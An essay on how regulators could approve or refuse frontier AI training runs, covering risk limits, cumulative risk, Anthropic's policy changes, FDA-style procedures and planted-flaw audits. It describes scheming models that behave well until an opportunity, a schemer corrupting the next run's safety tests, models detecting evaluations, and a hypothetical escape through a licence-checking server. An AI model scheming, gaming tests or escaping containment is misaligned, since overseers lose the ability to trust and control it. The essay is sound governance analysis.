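If one dangerous model in ten recognises every test and passes, the best evidence a developer could produce is ten times as likely to come from a safe run as from a dangerous one. A reviewer who starts out thinking that a run has a 20% chance of being dangerous can then lower that estimate only to about 2.4%. Under a 1% limit, she has to refuse the run however good the evidence is. A reviewer who starts at 3% is already below a 5% limit, so he could approve the run without any evidence.

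| Reviewer's estimate before reading | Lowest estimate the evidence allows | Limit of 0.25% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | Refuses every run | Refuses every run | Depends on the evidence |
| 3% | 0.3% | Refuses every run | Depends on the evidence | Could approve an empty file |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | Could approve an empty file | Could approve an empty file | Could approve an empty file |

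Good evidence changes a refusal to an approval in only two of the nine combinations. A law that set the limit but let each reviewer choose a starting estimate would therefore fix only half of the standard. Developers would lobby over who sat on the panel, since the choice of reviewers could affect the decision more than the evidence submitted.

### What each number counts

Greenblatt chose his 0.25% limit by weighing the danger against the deaths that delay would cause. It covers everything one company does over its whole life, but he would prefer to give the entire industry about 0.25% for all time and let companies divide it much as they trade pollution permits. He had some sympathy for 1%. He also considered 5%, and thought that cases for it would be easier to write, although even those would probably need near-perfect protection against theft.

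The same percentage limit on risk permits very different amounts of danger depending on what it applies to. Suppose that five companies each carry out two covered runs a year for ten years, or 100 runs in all, and that the risks are independent.

| What 0.25% covers | Risk allowed per run | Total risk for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 1 in 400 | 22% |
| Each company, each year | 1 in 800 | 12% |
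| Each company, over ten years | 1 in 8,000 | 1.2% |
| The whole industry, over ten years | 1 in 40,000 | 0.25% |

A limit of 1% on each run would give a total risk of 63%, and a limit of 5% would make a catastrophe almost certain. Limits of 1% or 5% make sense only as totals for a company or an industry.

Nuclear safety goals are much stricter. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the ordinary risk of accidental death for people living near a plant, or about 1 in 2 million a year. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, each person's chance of dying in it would equal the chance that it happened. Greenblatt's limit for a single company, spread over ten years, allows about 1 in 4,000 a year, which is 500 times the nuclear limit.

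The commission's engineers often use a more practical goal, a chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Across the roughly 94 reactors operating in the United States, that allows about one damaged core a century. A damaged core doesn't usually kill anyone, so although this goal looks closer to the AI figures, British nuclear targets for accidents that kill 100 people or more are a better comparison. The British regulator treats 1 in 100,000 a year as the most it should normally accept for a site, and its objective is 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues' figure for AI matches that objective.

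An AI regulator that adopted the nuclear risk figures today would halt frontier training, because nobody has evidence strong enough to show that a run's risk is as low as 1 in 2 million. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves that have run for decades. Even with that data, the American goals only guide the commission's rules, and a plant gets its licence by meeting those rules.

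A limit on each run's risk also leaves out some of the danger. Westover (2026), who predicted a rubber stamp in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could steal a company's training methods and use them harmfully even if the company never built a dangerous model. Every run could be within its limit while the company's total risk was well above any sensible limit.

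### Twenty approved runs

If each of n runs carries a risk r and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Twenty approved runs at 1% risk each carry a total risk of about 18%. At 0.25% each, the total is about 5%, nearly 20 times what Greenblatt would allow the company, even though every application used his figure.

The total is usually lower if the runs share a cause of failure. Suppose all 20 runs use the same containment design, and the 1% is the chance that it has a flaw any capable model would find. Then either the first run fails or none do, and the total for all 20 is still 1%. The highest possible total is 20%, which would require that at most one of the runs could fail.

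A mixture of shared and separate causes is more realistic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer's methods are sound and each run carries a 0.1% risk, and a 10% chance that they are flawed and each run carries about a 9% risk. A reviewer who can't tell which is true would estimate the risk of each run at about 1%, but the total risk over 20 runs is about 10%. After 20 harmless runs, the chance that the methods are flawed would fall from 10% to under 2%.

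That reassurance is much weaker if the flaw is scheming, because a scheming model may behave well until it has a good opportunity. The runs may also affect each other. If an undetected schemer from the eighth run helps write the training data or safety tests for the ninth, the ninth is more dangerous than its file indicates. The formula then understates the total risk because its inputs are wrong.

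Someone therefore has to track the total risk. The government project Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. A regulator with such a team could refuse the twelfth run because the first eleven had used up the allowance. The twelfth developer would find this unfair if its run was the safest, but a limit on total risk can't work any other way.

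### A limit that depends on rivals

All of these limits are absolute: a run's risk has to be below a number whatever anyone else does. Under a comparative standard, the test is whether the run would add to the world's risk, given what other developers will do.

Suppose a foreign rival plans a run with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a domestic developer applies for one with a 1% chance. Under a 0.25% limit, the regulator refuses the domestic run and the world still faces the rival's 5% risk. If the regulator approves it and the rival carries on regardless, the total risk is about 6%. But a strong domestic model might win the rival's customers and investors. If there were a 50% chance that the rival then gave up its run, the total would fall to about 3.5%. Approval lowers the total risk if the chance of the rival giving up is more than about one in five.

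This is a serious argument, and a regulator that ignores it may refuse a run and leave the world in more danger. But nobody can measure the chance that a rival will give up. The standard also gets looser as the rival looks worse. If the rival's run carried a 40% risk and the chance of stopping it were still even, the comparative standard would permit a domestic run with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Each developer can also make this argument about the others. Greenblatt expected company leaders to be more optimistic about their own conduct than outsiders are, and the less responsible ones to reason in much the same way.

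Anthropic has moved from the first kind of standard towards the second. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". That standard is absolute, though it gives no number. Anthropic dropped it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

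The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a lead would be rare, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, repeats this.

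Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe its commitments amounted to "binding ourselves to the mast". On his account, the old promise was always weaker than it sounded. This defends Anthropic against the charge of breaking its word, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the promise.

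*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a second justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high capability threshold, because it would then have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Any absolute limit creates the same incentive when the company does its own measuring, though the problem would be smaller if a regulator had its own testers. A comparative standard instead gives developers a reason to describe their rivals as reckless, which outsiders would find harder to check than a test score.

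Commentators also disagree about whether rivals would behave the same way whatever Anthropic did. Amodei says that Anthropic's founders believed a careful company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that by racing, Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and that this is a poor trade if even the best practices are inadequate. If thezvi is right, Anthropic causes part of the danger it takes as given, and a comparative assessment that leaves this out will allow too much risk.

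In its policy, Anthropic still favors an absolute standard for the industry. It thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. It therefore claims only that one company can't keep to the limit alone, not that the limit is wrong. National run-by-run approval falls between a single company's policy and industry-wide rules, since it would bind every domestic rival but no foreign one. It would leave much less room for the comparative argument than a voluntary policy does, and the government has tools against foreign rivals that a company lacks, such as export controls. I therefore think a regulator should be more skeptical of the comparative argument than Anthropic was.

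The company has since delayed its next pretraining run without a matching delay from its rivals, which is more than its policy seems to require. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a policy on the speed of research. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news of the delay. One day's trading is poor evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish every delay.

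### What refusal costs

Those who fear a halt say that every refusal harms people, most obviously those who die of diseases that a better model would have helped to cure. About 0.7% of the world's population, or some 56 million people, dies each year. If a new generation of AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths (an invented and generous figure), a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.07% of everyone alive. Counting only people now living, refusing for a year would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points.

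A year of work could plausibly remove that much risk from a run with a 1% risk, but not from a run whose risk was already 0.05%, which has less than that left to remove. The argument from benefits is therefore strong against limits as strict as the nuclear goals and weak against limits near 1%. Supporters of a halt would add that waiting is more attractive because existing models stay in use and because people not yet born would also lose everything in an extinction.

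Some opponents think the benefits would be lost. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause probably means an AI winter. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) sees little danger of development not restarting for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She also thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little.

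wolajacy's own premises favour her on the first point. wolajacy accepts that chips keep getting cheaper in the long run whatever investors do. If their cost for a given amount of computing halved every two years, a run that cost $10 billion today would cost about $300 million after ten years, which needs much less enthusiasm from investors. That makes a long delay more likely than a permanent one. But American reactor building shows that an industry can take decades to recover from losing its customers, and wolajacy is right that nobody can promise a restart on schedule.

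Another worry is that refusal binds only the developers who apply. A group that hides its run, or stays just under the compute threshold, could go on while careful companies wait. Supporters of a halt mostly respond by proposing controls on hardware. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a pause of perhaps ten years. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. The researchers think this is feasible because training needs so much infrastructure and a few companies dominate much of the chip supply chain. Governments would still have to monitor the training chips already in data centres, which are good enough to train today's best models.

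Amodei gives the most weight to the fear of rival states and rejects a pause partly because of it. Even Westover, who wants AI development to slow down, concedes that waiting for safety cases could take too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. Amodei estimates the American lead at six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a few refusals with delays that long could use up all of it.

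Westover and thezvi think the American lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress follows American work. thezvi adds that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that stopping autocratic states from dominating the world with AI is essential, but argues that winning a race to build an uncontrolled system might not achieve this, because such a system would be extremely dangerous wherever it was built. Her argument is convincing if loss of control is the likelier disaster, but less so to someone who thinks AI will probably be controllable and fears the people who would control it.

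The last drawback of a halt is a larger jump when training resumes. If the effective compute that a developer could afford tripled every year during a three-year halt, the first run afterwards could be 27 times as large as the last one before it. Evidence from old models would be a poor guide to the new one. A regulator could require developers to cover the gap in five steps, each at most a doubling, but they would have the chips to do it in one and a strong incentive to push for that. The chip proposal would shrink the jump, because factories wouldn't add training chips during the pause, but it wouldn't limit gains from better algorithms. Westover would also restrict how much compute companies use for AI research, which should slow those gains.

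An international halt that governments could enforce would remove most of the risk from rival states and much of the risk from unapproved developers. It would also remove the premise of the comparative standard, because there would be no rival's run to compare with. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a halt is about enforcement. If he wouldn't, his case for going ahead must rest entirely on the benefits lost in a pause and his confidence that development can be safe.

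Such an agreement could make safety cases easier to write. Anthropic's policy says developers wouldn't need to protect their model weights from parties bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If the strongest states joined the regime and kept to it, developers might no longer need the protection against theft that Greenblatt thought no company could reach in four years.

Much depends on whether the halt is enforced. If one government cheated while the others complied, it could take the lead with a programme that would have left it far behind in an open race, so a poorly enforced halt could be worse on this count than none. Nautilus notes that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Even a perfect halt would not prevent a jump in AI capabilities when it ended unless it also covered chips and algorithms. It would also further delay the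 benefits of better models, because no country would be developing them in the meantime.

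## Rules and tests that separate a working regime from either failure

Regulators have to apply a risk limit to each application, and a badly designed procedure can turn any limit into a halt or a rubber stamp. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why approval has worked for medicines. The regulator can demand tests and veto the next stage, and these powers support each other because companies test carefully when a veto depends on the results. A company with more drugs in development also has a reason not to mislead a regulator it will deal with again. The few developers that train frontier models would have the same reason.

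Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug reviewers mostly know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models, so the approval procedure has to rely on weaker evidence.

### Pass marks and step size

In the invented safety case, the limit was a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Suppose the regulator allots half of that to escape and half to theft. It also sets two estimates for every developer, a 1 in 10 chance that the run produces a dangerous model and a 1 in 50 chance that such a model tries to escape. To stay within the limit for escape, the barriers and monitors must then fail together no more than 1 time in 400.

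The regulator could publish a test instead of publishing "1 in 400" and arguing with each applicant about what the evidence supports. For example, it could require 1,200 escape attempts by the strongest available models with no success, which would support 1 in 400 at 95% confidence. The regulator and the applicant could still argue about how good the attackers were, but they couldn't settle on a figure halfway between their estimates.

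A published test protects against both bargaining and officials who invent new objections. But developers may build barriers that pass the published test and do little else, and a pass mark written in January may miss a danger that researchers discover in June. A regulator that can't change the mark has to approve runs that carry the new danger, while one that can change it at will can stop any developer. American reactor builders also found that changes during construction can be expensive. One compromise would let the regulator tighten a mark during a run only on written evidence of a new danger, with the change lapsing after 90 days unless the regulator confirms it. The regulator could loosen a mark only between applications.

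Small steps help reviewers judge each run, and the regulator could adjust the step size according to how well the developer forecasts its own models' results. Before a run, the developer gives a range for each of 20 test scores and says that it is 90% sure of each range. About two results should fall outside their ranges. If the ranges were well judged and the misses independent, six or more would fall outside only about 1% of the time, so six or more misses would halve the next permitted step. A later run with few misses would restore the step size, since a step that could only shrink would end in a halt. Developers could cheat by giving very wide ranges, so the regulator would have to reject any range that reaches past a capability threshold.

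### When the regulator says nothing

American drug law lets a company test a new drug on people if the FDA doesn't object, but requires the agency's approval before the company can sell it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The current rules, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, exempt a drug under trial from the approval needed for marketing. Until 1962 a company could also sell a drug if the FDA didn't object in time, which is why Frances Kelsey had to keep finding the thalidomide application incomplete.

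The difference makes sense because a mistaken permission does much less damage at the trial stage. A first trial usually involves a few dozen people who have agreed to take part, and their doctors can stop it at the first bad sign. Once a drug is on sale, millions may take it before anyone notices a problem.

The default is reversed for trials involving patients who can't consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. According to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations, the company may not start without written authorisation from the FDA, which must answer within 30 days.

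The rule for clinical trials on patients who can't consent is a better model for frontier training than the rule for ordinary early trials. A training run resembles an early trial because it happens in a controlled place and people learn from it, but the people it could kill have not agreed to take part. Under a similar rule, a developer would need written approval, and the regulator would have to answer by a fixed date. The written requirement would keep an understaffed regulator from approving runs it hasn't read about, and the deadline would keep applications from waiting for years, as those for genetically modified crops did in Europe.

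This arrangement fails if nothing happens when the regulator misses the date. The law could send late files to a second panel, or let the developer ask a court to order a decision, though not an approval. It could also keep the 30-day silence rule for runs that repeat an approved design with slightly more compute. That would free reviewers for the difficult files, but it would give developers a reason to describe novel runs as repeats, much as Boeing described its new flight software as a minor change.

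### What deadlines did to drug approvals

Fixed dates can also cause bad approvals. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline. In a March 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before those deadlines later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label.

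FDA officials said they couldn't reproduce a study's numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. One said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but the study had placed most drugs outside that group. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said the FDA wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, set out the agency's side in a letter.

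Carpenter rechecked his data, admitted leaving out four or five warnings, said the FDA's records had missed many as well, and released his raw data. The revised figures for 1993 to 2005 were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11), according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A gap that size is unlikely to be chance, but it depends on how a few drugs are classified. If the researchers had wrongly counted four of the 13, the 15% would fall to 10%.

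*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) followed drug approvals up to 2007. Drugs approved in the two months before the deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and about 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covers 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010 and reports a smaller effect. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent after approvals near the deadline (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

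These are correlations, and the drugs that take until the last week may be the harder ones to judge. The evidence that deadlines change the timing of decisions is stronger. After the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, the surge in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. The FDA has also said that it approves most drugs near the deadline.

Removing formal deadlines wouldn't prevent rushed approvals. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects, including deaths. They attribute this to officials hurrying to finish pending work. They suggest spreading approvals evenly over the year, or giving some drugs that pass review in busy periods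 a second review before final approval.

An AI regulator could easily do the second, because it would have few files. It should also have reviewers write the conditions for a training run first. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the labelling and the plan for managing a drug's risks suffer in the last weeks of a drug review. The conditions are the equivalent for a training run, and the safety of a contained run mostly depends on them.

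### Reviewers, paid opponents and published reasons

Reviewers who work inside a company can see raw test records, not just the summary in the file, so it is harder for a weak case to pass. In an interview in Hendrix (2023), *An FDA for AI?*, Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that regulators get this information because they decide on approval, and he thinks the FDA built up its expertise that way. Voluntary testing gives the government much less information, because it has to find the danger itself instead of the company having to prove safety.

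Inside access needs staff. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts the budget of the federal centre that tests AI models at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million. He also warns that private auditors paid by the laboratories could become rubber stamps. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes have a related weakness even if the public pays them, because people who spend two years in a laboratory tend to adopt its assumptions. Moving them between companies every year would help, though each move loses some of what they have learned.

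A second team's only job could be to attack the case. OpenAI's dissent reports do something similar, but the dissenter works for the company that wants the run. An outside team would guard against a rubber stamp, but if it were paid for every objection, it would object to everything and push the regime towards a halt. It should therefore get a salary, plus a bonus only when a third party confirms that a flaw it found would take the risk over the limit. If the team found no flaw, that would still be weak evidence of safety. Carpenter and Ezell recall that banks passed stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis because the tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

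Published reasons make both indefinite halts and rubber stamps easier to detect. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and in July 2025 it published more than 200 decision letters, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. A refusal that names a fault gives the developer something to fix, and publishing it lets other developers check whether the regulator holds them to the same standard. Sexton notes that when the government lifted the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, it never explained what had changed to make the model safe.

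Full publication has an unusual drawback for AI, because a detailed explanation of how a monitor could fail would help thieves and might end up in the next model's training data. The regulator could publish which pass mark the case missed and by how much, and give the technical details only to a legislative committee and other regulators.

### Stopping a run, appealing and ending a halt

The power to revoke makes officials more willing to approve training runs. That makes an indefinite halt less likely, but it can also make officials careless, because they expect to catch any mistake later. Stopping a run comes too late to fix some mistakes. A failed drug sits on a shelf, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal the weights of a model that its developer never released. A stop order therefore has to cover what happens to the weights as well as the run.

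Regulators also fail to follow up on approvals. Five years after the FDA approved its new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 promises they had made to do further studies. A permit that expires unless the developer delivers the promised evidence would avoid this problem, because the regulator wouldn't have to act. Automatic triggers help for the same reason, and they spare officials from admitting that the approval was a mistake. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, relies only on the power to stop a model. Private auditors would report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should go ahead.

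Appeals protect developers from a hostile regulator, but they can also make a good regulator's decisions less accurate at separating safe runs from dangerous ones. Suppose a regulator approves 60% of safe runs and 10% of dangerous ones, a ratio of 6 to 1. Developers appeal every refusal, and the panel overturns half of the mistaken refusals and a tenth of the correct ones. The regime now approves 80% of safe runs and 19% of dangerous ones, so the ratio drops to about 4 to 1, even though the panel is fairly good at its job. If the paid opponents may also appeal against approvals, and the panel is equally good at judging those, the regime approves 74% of safe runs and 14% of dangerous ones, or about 5 to 1. The panel would do less damage if it decided only whether the regulator had applied its published pass marks correctly.

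A stop should take effect while the appeal is pending. When the FDA revised its trial rules, some commenters asked that holds not involving patient safety wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency answered that it had designed the procedure for reviewers with little time to decide. But it later accepted a deadline, and under *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999), it must reply in writing within 30 days after a company has answered every point behind a hold. A refused AI developer would need the same guarantee, or it could have to wait in the queue again after each correction.

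If the regime starts from a halt, the law should set dates for reviewing it. A halt that expires unless renewed gives developers a reason to wait and lobby, while one that continues until someone ends it can outlast its purpose. The law could instead require the regulator, at each review, to publish what evidence is missing and approve at least one experiment that might supply it, behind the strongest barriers available, as biologists did with the mouse virus. If two reviews in a row listed the same missing evidence and no experiment to obtain it, outsiders would have good reason to call the halt indefinite.

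### One state's veto or a majority

An international body has to decide how many states must agree to a run. Suppose it has 15 members, and each, judging independently, would vote to approve 95% of safe runs and 30% of dangerous ones. The table shows the chance of approval under three voting rules. The third column assumes that one state refuses everything out of rivalry, and the last column assumes that two host countries and their eight allies always vote for each other's runs.

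| Votes needed | Safe run, all judge independently | Safe run, one state always refuses | Dangerous run, ten states always approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 15 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 100% |
| 13 of 15 | 96% | 85% | 16% |
| All 15 | 46% | 0% | 0.2% |

A single-state veto stops more than half of safe runs even when every government votes honestly, and a ten-vote rule lets the two hosts and their allies approve anything. A thirteen-vote rule is much better than either, but 16% is still far too high if dangerous applications are common.

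Any single state could also have the power to delay a run once, for 30 days, and force a second review. That would let a worried government raise an alarm without giving a rival a veto.

Merlin Stein, Dunlop's co-author, described to Hendrix another method, which drug regulators use. Countries with matching standards accept each other's approvals, and countries outside the arrangement raise their standards to join. Each regulator would then have less reason to repeat the work. Most aviation authorities, for example, accepted the American certificate for the 737 MAX. For AI, it would be safer for countries to accept each other's refusals than each other's approvals.

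### Planted cases

The law can require regular tests of a regulator's reviewers, since nobody can measure its false approvals by waiting for catastrophes. A small separate unit takes a realistic application and inserts a flaw that would push the risk over the limit, such as a log of escape attempts that counts the same attempts twice. Reviewers know that some files contain planted flaws but not which. After they record their decision and before anyone issues a permit, the unit reveals which files it altered.

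If reviewers miss a share m of such flaws, the chance that they catch all of n planted cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that a perfect record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

A regulator that catches ten flaws out of ten might still miss about a quarter of flaws overall (m = 26%). Showing a miss rate under 5% takes 59 catches in a row, and under 1% takes 299. If the reviewers miss one flaw, they need 93 cases instead of 59 to show a rate under 5%.

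Frontier developers might submit ten real applications a year, so 59 complete fakes would swamp the reviewers. The unit could instead plant flaws in single sections, which take only days to review, and several countries could pool their results. But those results would measure how well reviewers spot a bad section, not how well they judge whether the sections fit together.

Keeping the tests secret is also difficult, because reviewers with inside access know which runs are real. The unit could give two review teams different versions of the same genuine file. Even then, a reviewer who suspects a test will read more carefully, so the score will be too high. Evaluators have the same problem with models that suspect a test. Secret tests can reveal high failure rates. In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of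 70 attempts.

A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted flaw, so the unit also has to plant sound cases. These could describe runs for models much weaker than ones that millions of people already use safely. If reviewers refused all of 59 flawed cases and passed all of 59 sound ones, each error rate would be under 5%, and they would be at least 19 times as likely to pass a sound case as a flawed one. That ratio would be enough to meet Greenblatt's limit if 3% of proposed runs were dangerous, but if 20% were, the ratio would have to be about 100 to 1. The unit can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of, and reviewers would still pass an accurate file on a model that hides its aims perfectly.

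### Signs an outsider could watch

A regulator's approval rate doesn't by itself show whether it is too strict or too lax, because the rate depends on how many proposed runs are safe and on what one counts. Of 302 new drugs whose makers first applied to the FDA between 2000 and 2012, the agency approved half on the first application and almost three quarters eventually. A critic could call the first figure obstruction and the second laxity, though both describe the same reviewers and the same drugs. The 151 drugs refused at first are more informative. The agency later approved 71 of them and never approved the other 80, so a refusal wasn't always final and applying again didn't guarantee approval.

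| Sign | Working regime | Indefinite halt | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusals | Name a missed pass mark and what would meet it | Cite general doubt, or set demands nobody can meet | Mostly concern missing paperwork |
| Cases revised and then passed | A fair share, with new tests in the file | Almost none | Many, with new wording and the same tests |
| Time to decide | Longer for harder cases | Long for every case, or the clock keeps restarting | Short, or bunched just before the deadline |
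| Planted cases | Reviewers catch flawed ones and pass sound ones | Reviewers refuse flawed and sound ones alike | Reviewers pass many flawed ones |
| Incidents after approval | A few small ones, which monitors catch and which lead to new conditions | None, because nothing runs | The same kind recurs, or outsiders find it first |

Most of these signs can mislead on their own. A regulator may cite general doubt because the applications are hopeless. A developer can add new tests that prove nothing, so someone has to read the revised files as well as count them. The planted cases are the hardest sign to fake if a separate unit runs them and publishes the scores.

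Incident counts need careful interpretation, because a count of zero may mean that nobody is looking. The FDA took at least one later safety action on 98 of the 174 new treatments it approved between 2011 and 2015, but few people would conclude that more than half of those approvals were wrong. An AI regulator would need a working system for reporting incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort such reports among the choices that California still has to make under its own law.

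Disagreement inside the regulator is another useful sign. At least one FDA reviewer disagreed during the review of 42 of those 174 treatments (24%). If an AI regulator's reviewers never disagreed about evidence this uncertain, they would probably be copying each other or afraid to object.

### One run through the regime

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical safety case asks a regulator that has adopted these rules to approve four months of reinforcement learning on software tasks. The published pass marks require 1,200 escape attempts with no successes, and an argument about theft. The regulator has 60 days to answer.

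On day 45 the regulator refuses the application. The file contains results from 500 attempts with no escape, which is too few to support a claimed failure rate below about 1 in 170. Combined with the regulator's two fixed estimates, that rate puts the risk from escape at about 1 in 83,000, which exceeds the whole limit, not just the half reserved for escape. The file also doesn't cover theft. In its refusal letter, the regulator names both faults, explains how to correct them, and promises an answer within 30 days of a complete reply. The developer complains that more testing will take three weeks, but the pass mark was public before the developer applied.

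On the 640th attempt of the new tests, an attacking model reaches an outside machine through the server that checks software licences. The developer closes that route and has to restart the count. With unlimited restarts, any system would eventually pass. Barriers with a failure rate exactly at the limit pass one series of 1,200 attempts about 5% of the time, and at least one of two series about 10% of the time, so the rules allow only one restart. In the second series, no attempt succeeds.

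To reduce the risk from theft, the developer lowers the hacking score at which the run stops automatically, so that a stolen copy would be little more useful than models anyone can already download. The paid opponents dispute this, but the reviewers accept it by four votes to one and publish the dissent. One of the two review teams was given, without being told, an altered file in which 300 of the 1,200 attempts are duplicates, and it catches the flaw.

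The regulator approves eight weeks of training, after which the developer must apply to renew. The conditions are no internet connection, a fixed computing budget, a named list of users, tests every two weeks and the lower automatic stop.

In the fifth week the model's hacking score passes the threshold and the run stops. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous or that the approval was wrong. The developer seals the weights and appeals, arguing that the model had only learned the style of the test. The panel has ten days to decide, and it considers only whether the score passed the threshold on the published test.

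The developer can apply again, but the regulator now puts the chance that the run produces a dangerous model at 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 10, so the barriers and monitors must fail together no more than 1 time in 2,000. To show that, the developer needs 6,000 clean attempts, which would take 15 weeks at its earlier pace.
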